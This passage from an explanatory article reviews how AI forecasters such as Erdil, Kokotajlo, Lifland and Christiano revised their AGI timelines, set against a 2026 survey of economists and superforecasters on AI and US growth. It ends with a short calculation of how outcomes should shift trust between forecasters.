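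Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether better software alone could sustain the feedback loop. In the scenario they discuss with Patel, the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed, but AI uses it so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too limited to give this a high probability. He and Kokotajlo agree that even the probability Erdil gives it is high enough for governments to need a plan.

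Erdil's dates also seem to have moved. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his earlier forecast as 30 to 35 years or more. The size of the shift is uncertain because that forecast was about large effects on economic growth, and the summary's writer had not listened to the podcast.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By November 2025 these had moved to 2030 and 2035. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a further update that December, which put superintelligence in 2034. After better coding agents arrived, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*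 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the dates. Three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for that jump. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, half reached a superhuman researcher by February 2027. But a result that surprising may mean the model is wrong, in which case those futures are a poor guide too. Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation. Several simpler extrapolations point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though these also assume that the recent pace holds or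 increases.

### Economists and superforecasters

Forecasters who were asked about growth gave much more moderate answers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 working paper, is based on a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public took part (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

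The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Typical government and private forecasts were 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026), the average economist gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave a 14 percent chance to the rapid scenario alone, in which AI outperforms people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030.

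Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) also reports what respondents expected for 2050 if the rapid scenario came true: growth of 3.5 percent a year, about 10 million fewer jobs, and 80 percent of wealth held by the richest tenth. Those would be large changes for a society, though the US economy already grew by at least 3.5 percent a year in the late 1990s.

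The survey closed before this year's mathematics results and METR's report, so the economists might now give the rapid scenario more than 14 percent. That alone would not lead them to forecast explosive growth, because they expected growth of only 3.5 percent even if the scenario was certain. Their caution is mostly about how much AI's capabilities would raise economic output.

Some individual forecasts were extremely far from the medians. One superforecaster, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, gave the rapid scenario a 49 percent chance and predicted growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050. At that rate the economy would become about 260 times as large in 20 years, while at 3.5 percent it would double.

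### What a change of mind is worth

Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all came to expect faster change this autumn, but their forecasts are not independent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as naming two main reasons: AI's results in mathematics and computer science, and the reports from METR and Anthropic. Patel relies on the same two, and METR's report was the AI Futures Project's biggest reason. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also helped Patel research and write his essay. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, all three forecasts are too early.

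Their agreement does show which arguments persuaded well-informed people. Christiano admits that AI has moved much faster than he anticipated, and in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026), he expects it to start automating AI research, as it has already started to do with mathematics. Such an admission is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it can't replace the missing evidence about whether automating AI research would lead to similar progress in other fields.

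Informed opinion has also swung back and forth. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes forecasts of short timelines after the first reasoning models in late 2024, skepticism in 2025, and then, in early 2026, sudden predictions of an imminent intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz complains that many of this November's revisions were overdue, since METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

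Even the outcome will not show clearly who was the better forecaster. Suppose someone trusts Erdil and Kokotajlo equally today, and takes their chances of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as 20 and 50 percent. Afterward, the odds that Erdil had the better forecast should be

*old odds × (Erdil's chance of what happened ÷ Kokotajlo's chance of what happened)*

If no explosion comes, the ratio is 80 to 50, so trust in Erdil should rise only from 50 to about 62 percent. If one comes, trust in Kokotajlo should rise to about 71 percent. Many smaller predictions would be more informative. Erdil has made two for 2027, the laundry-folding robots and AI that can beat any game on Steam.
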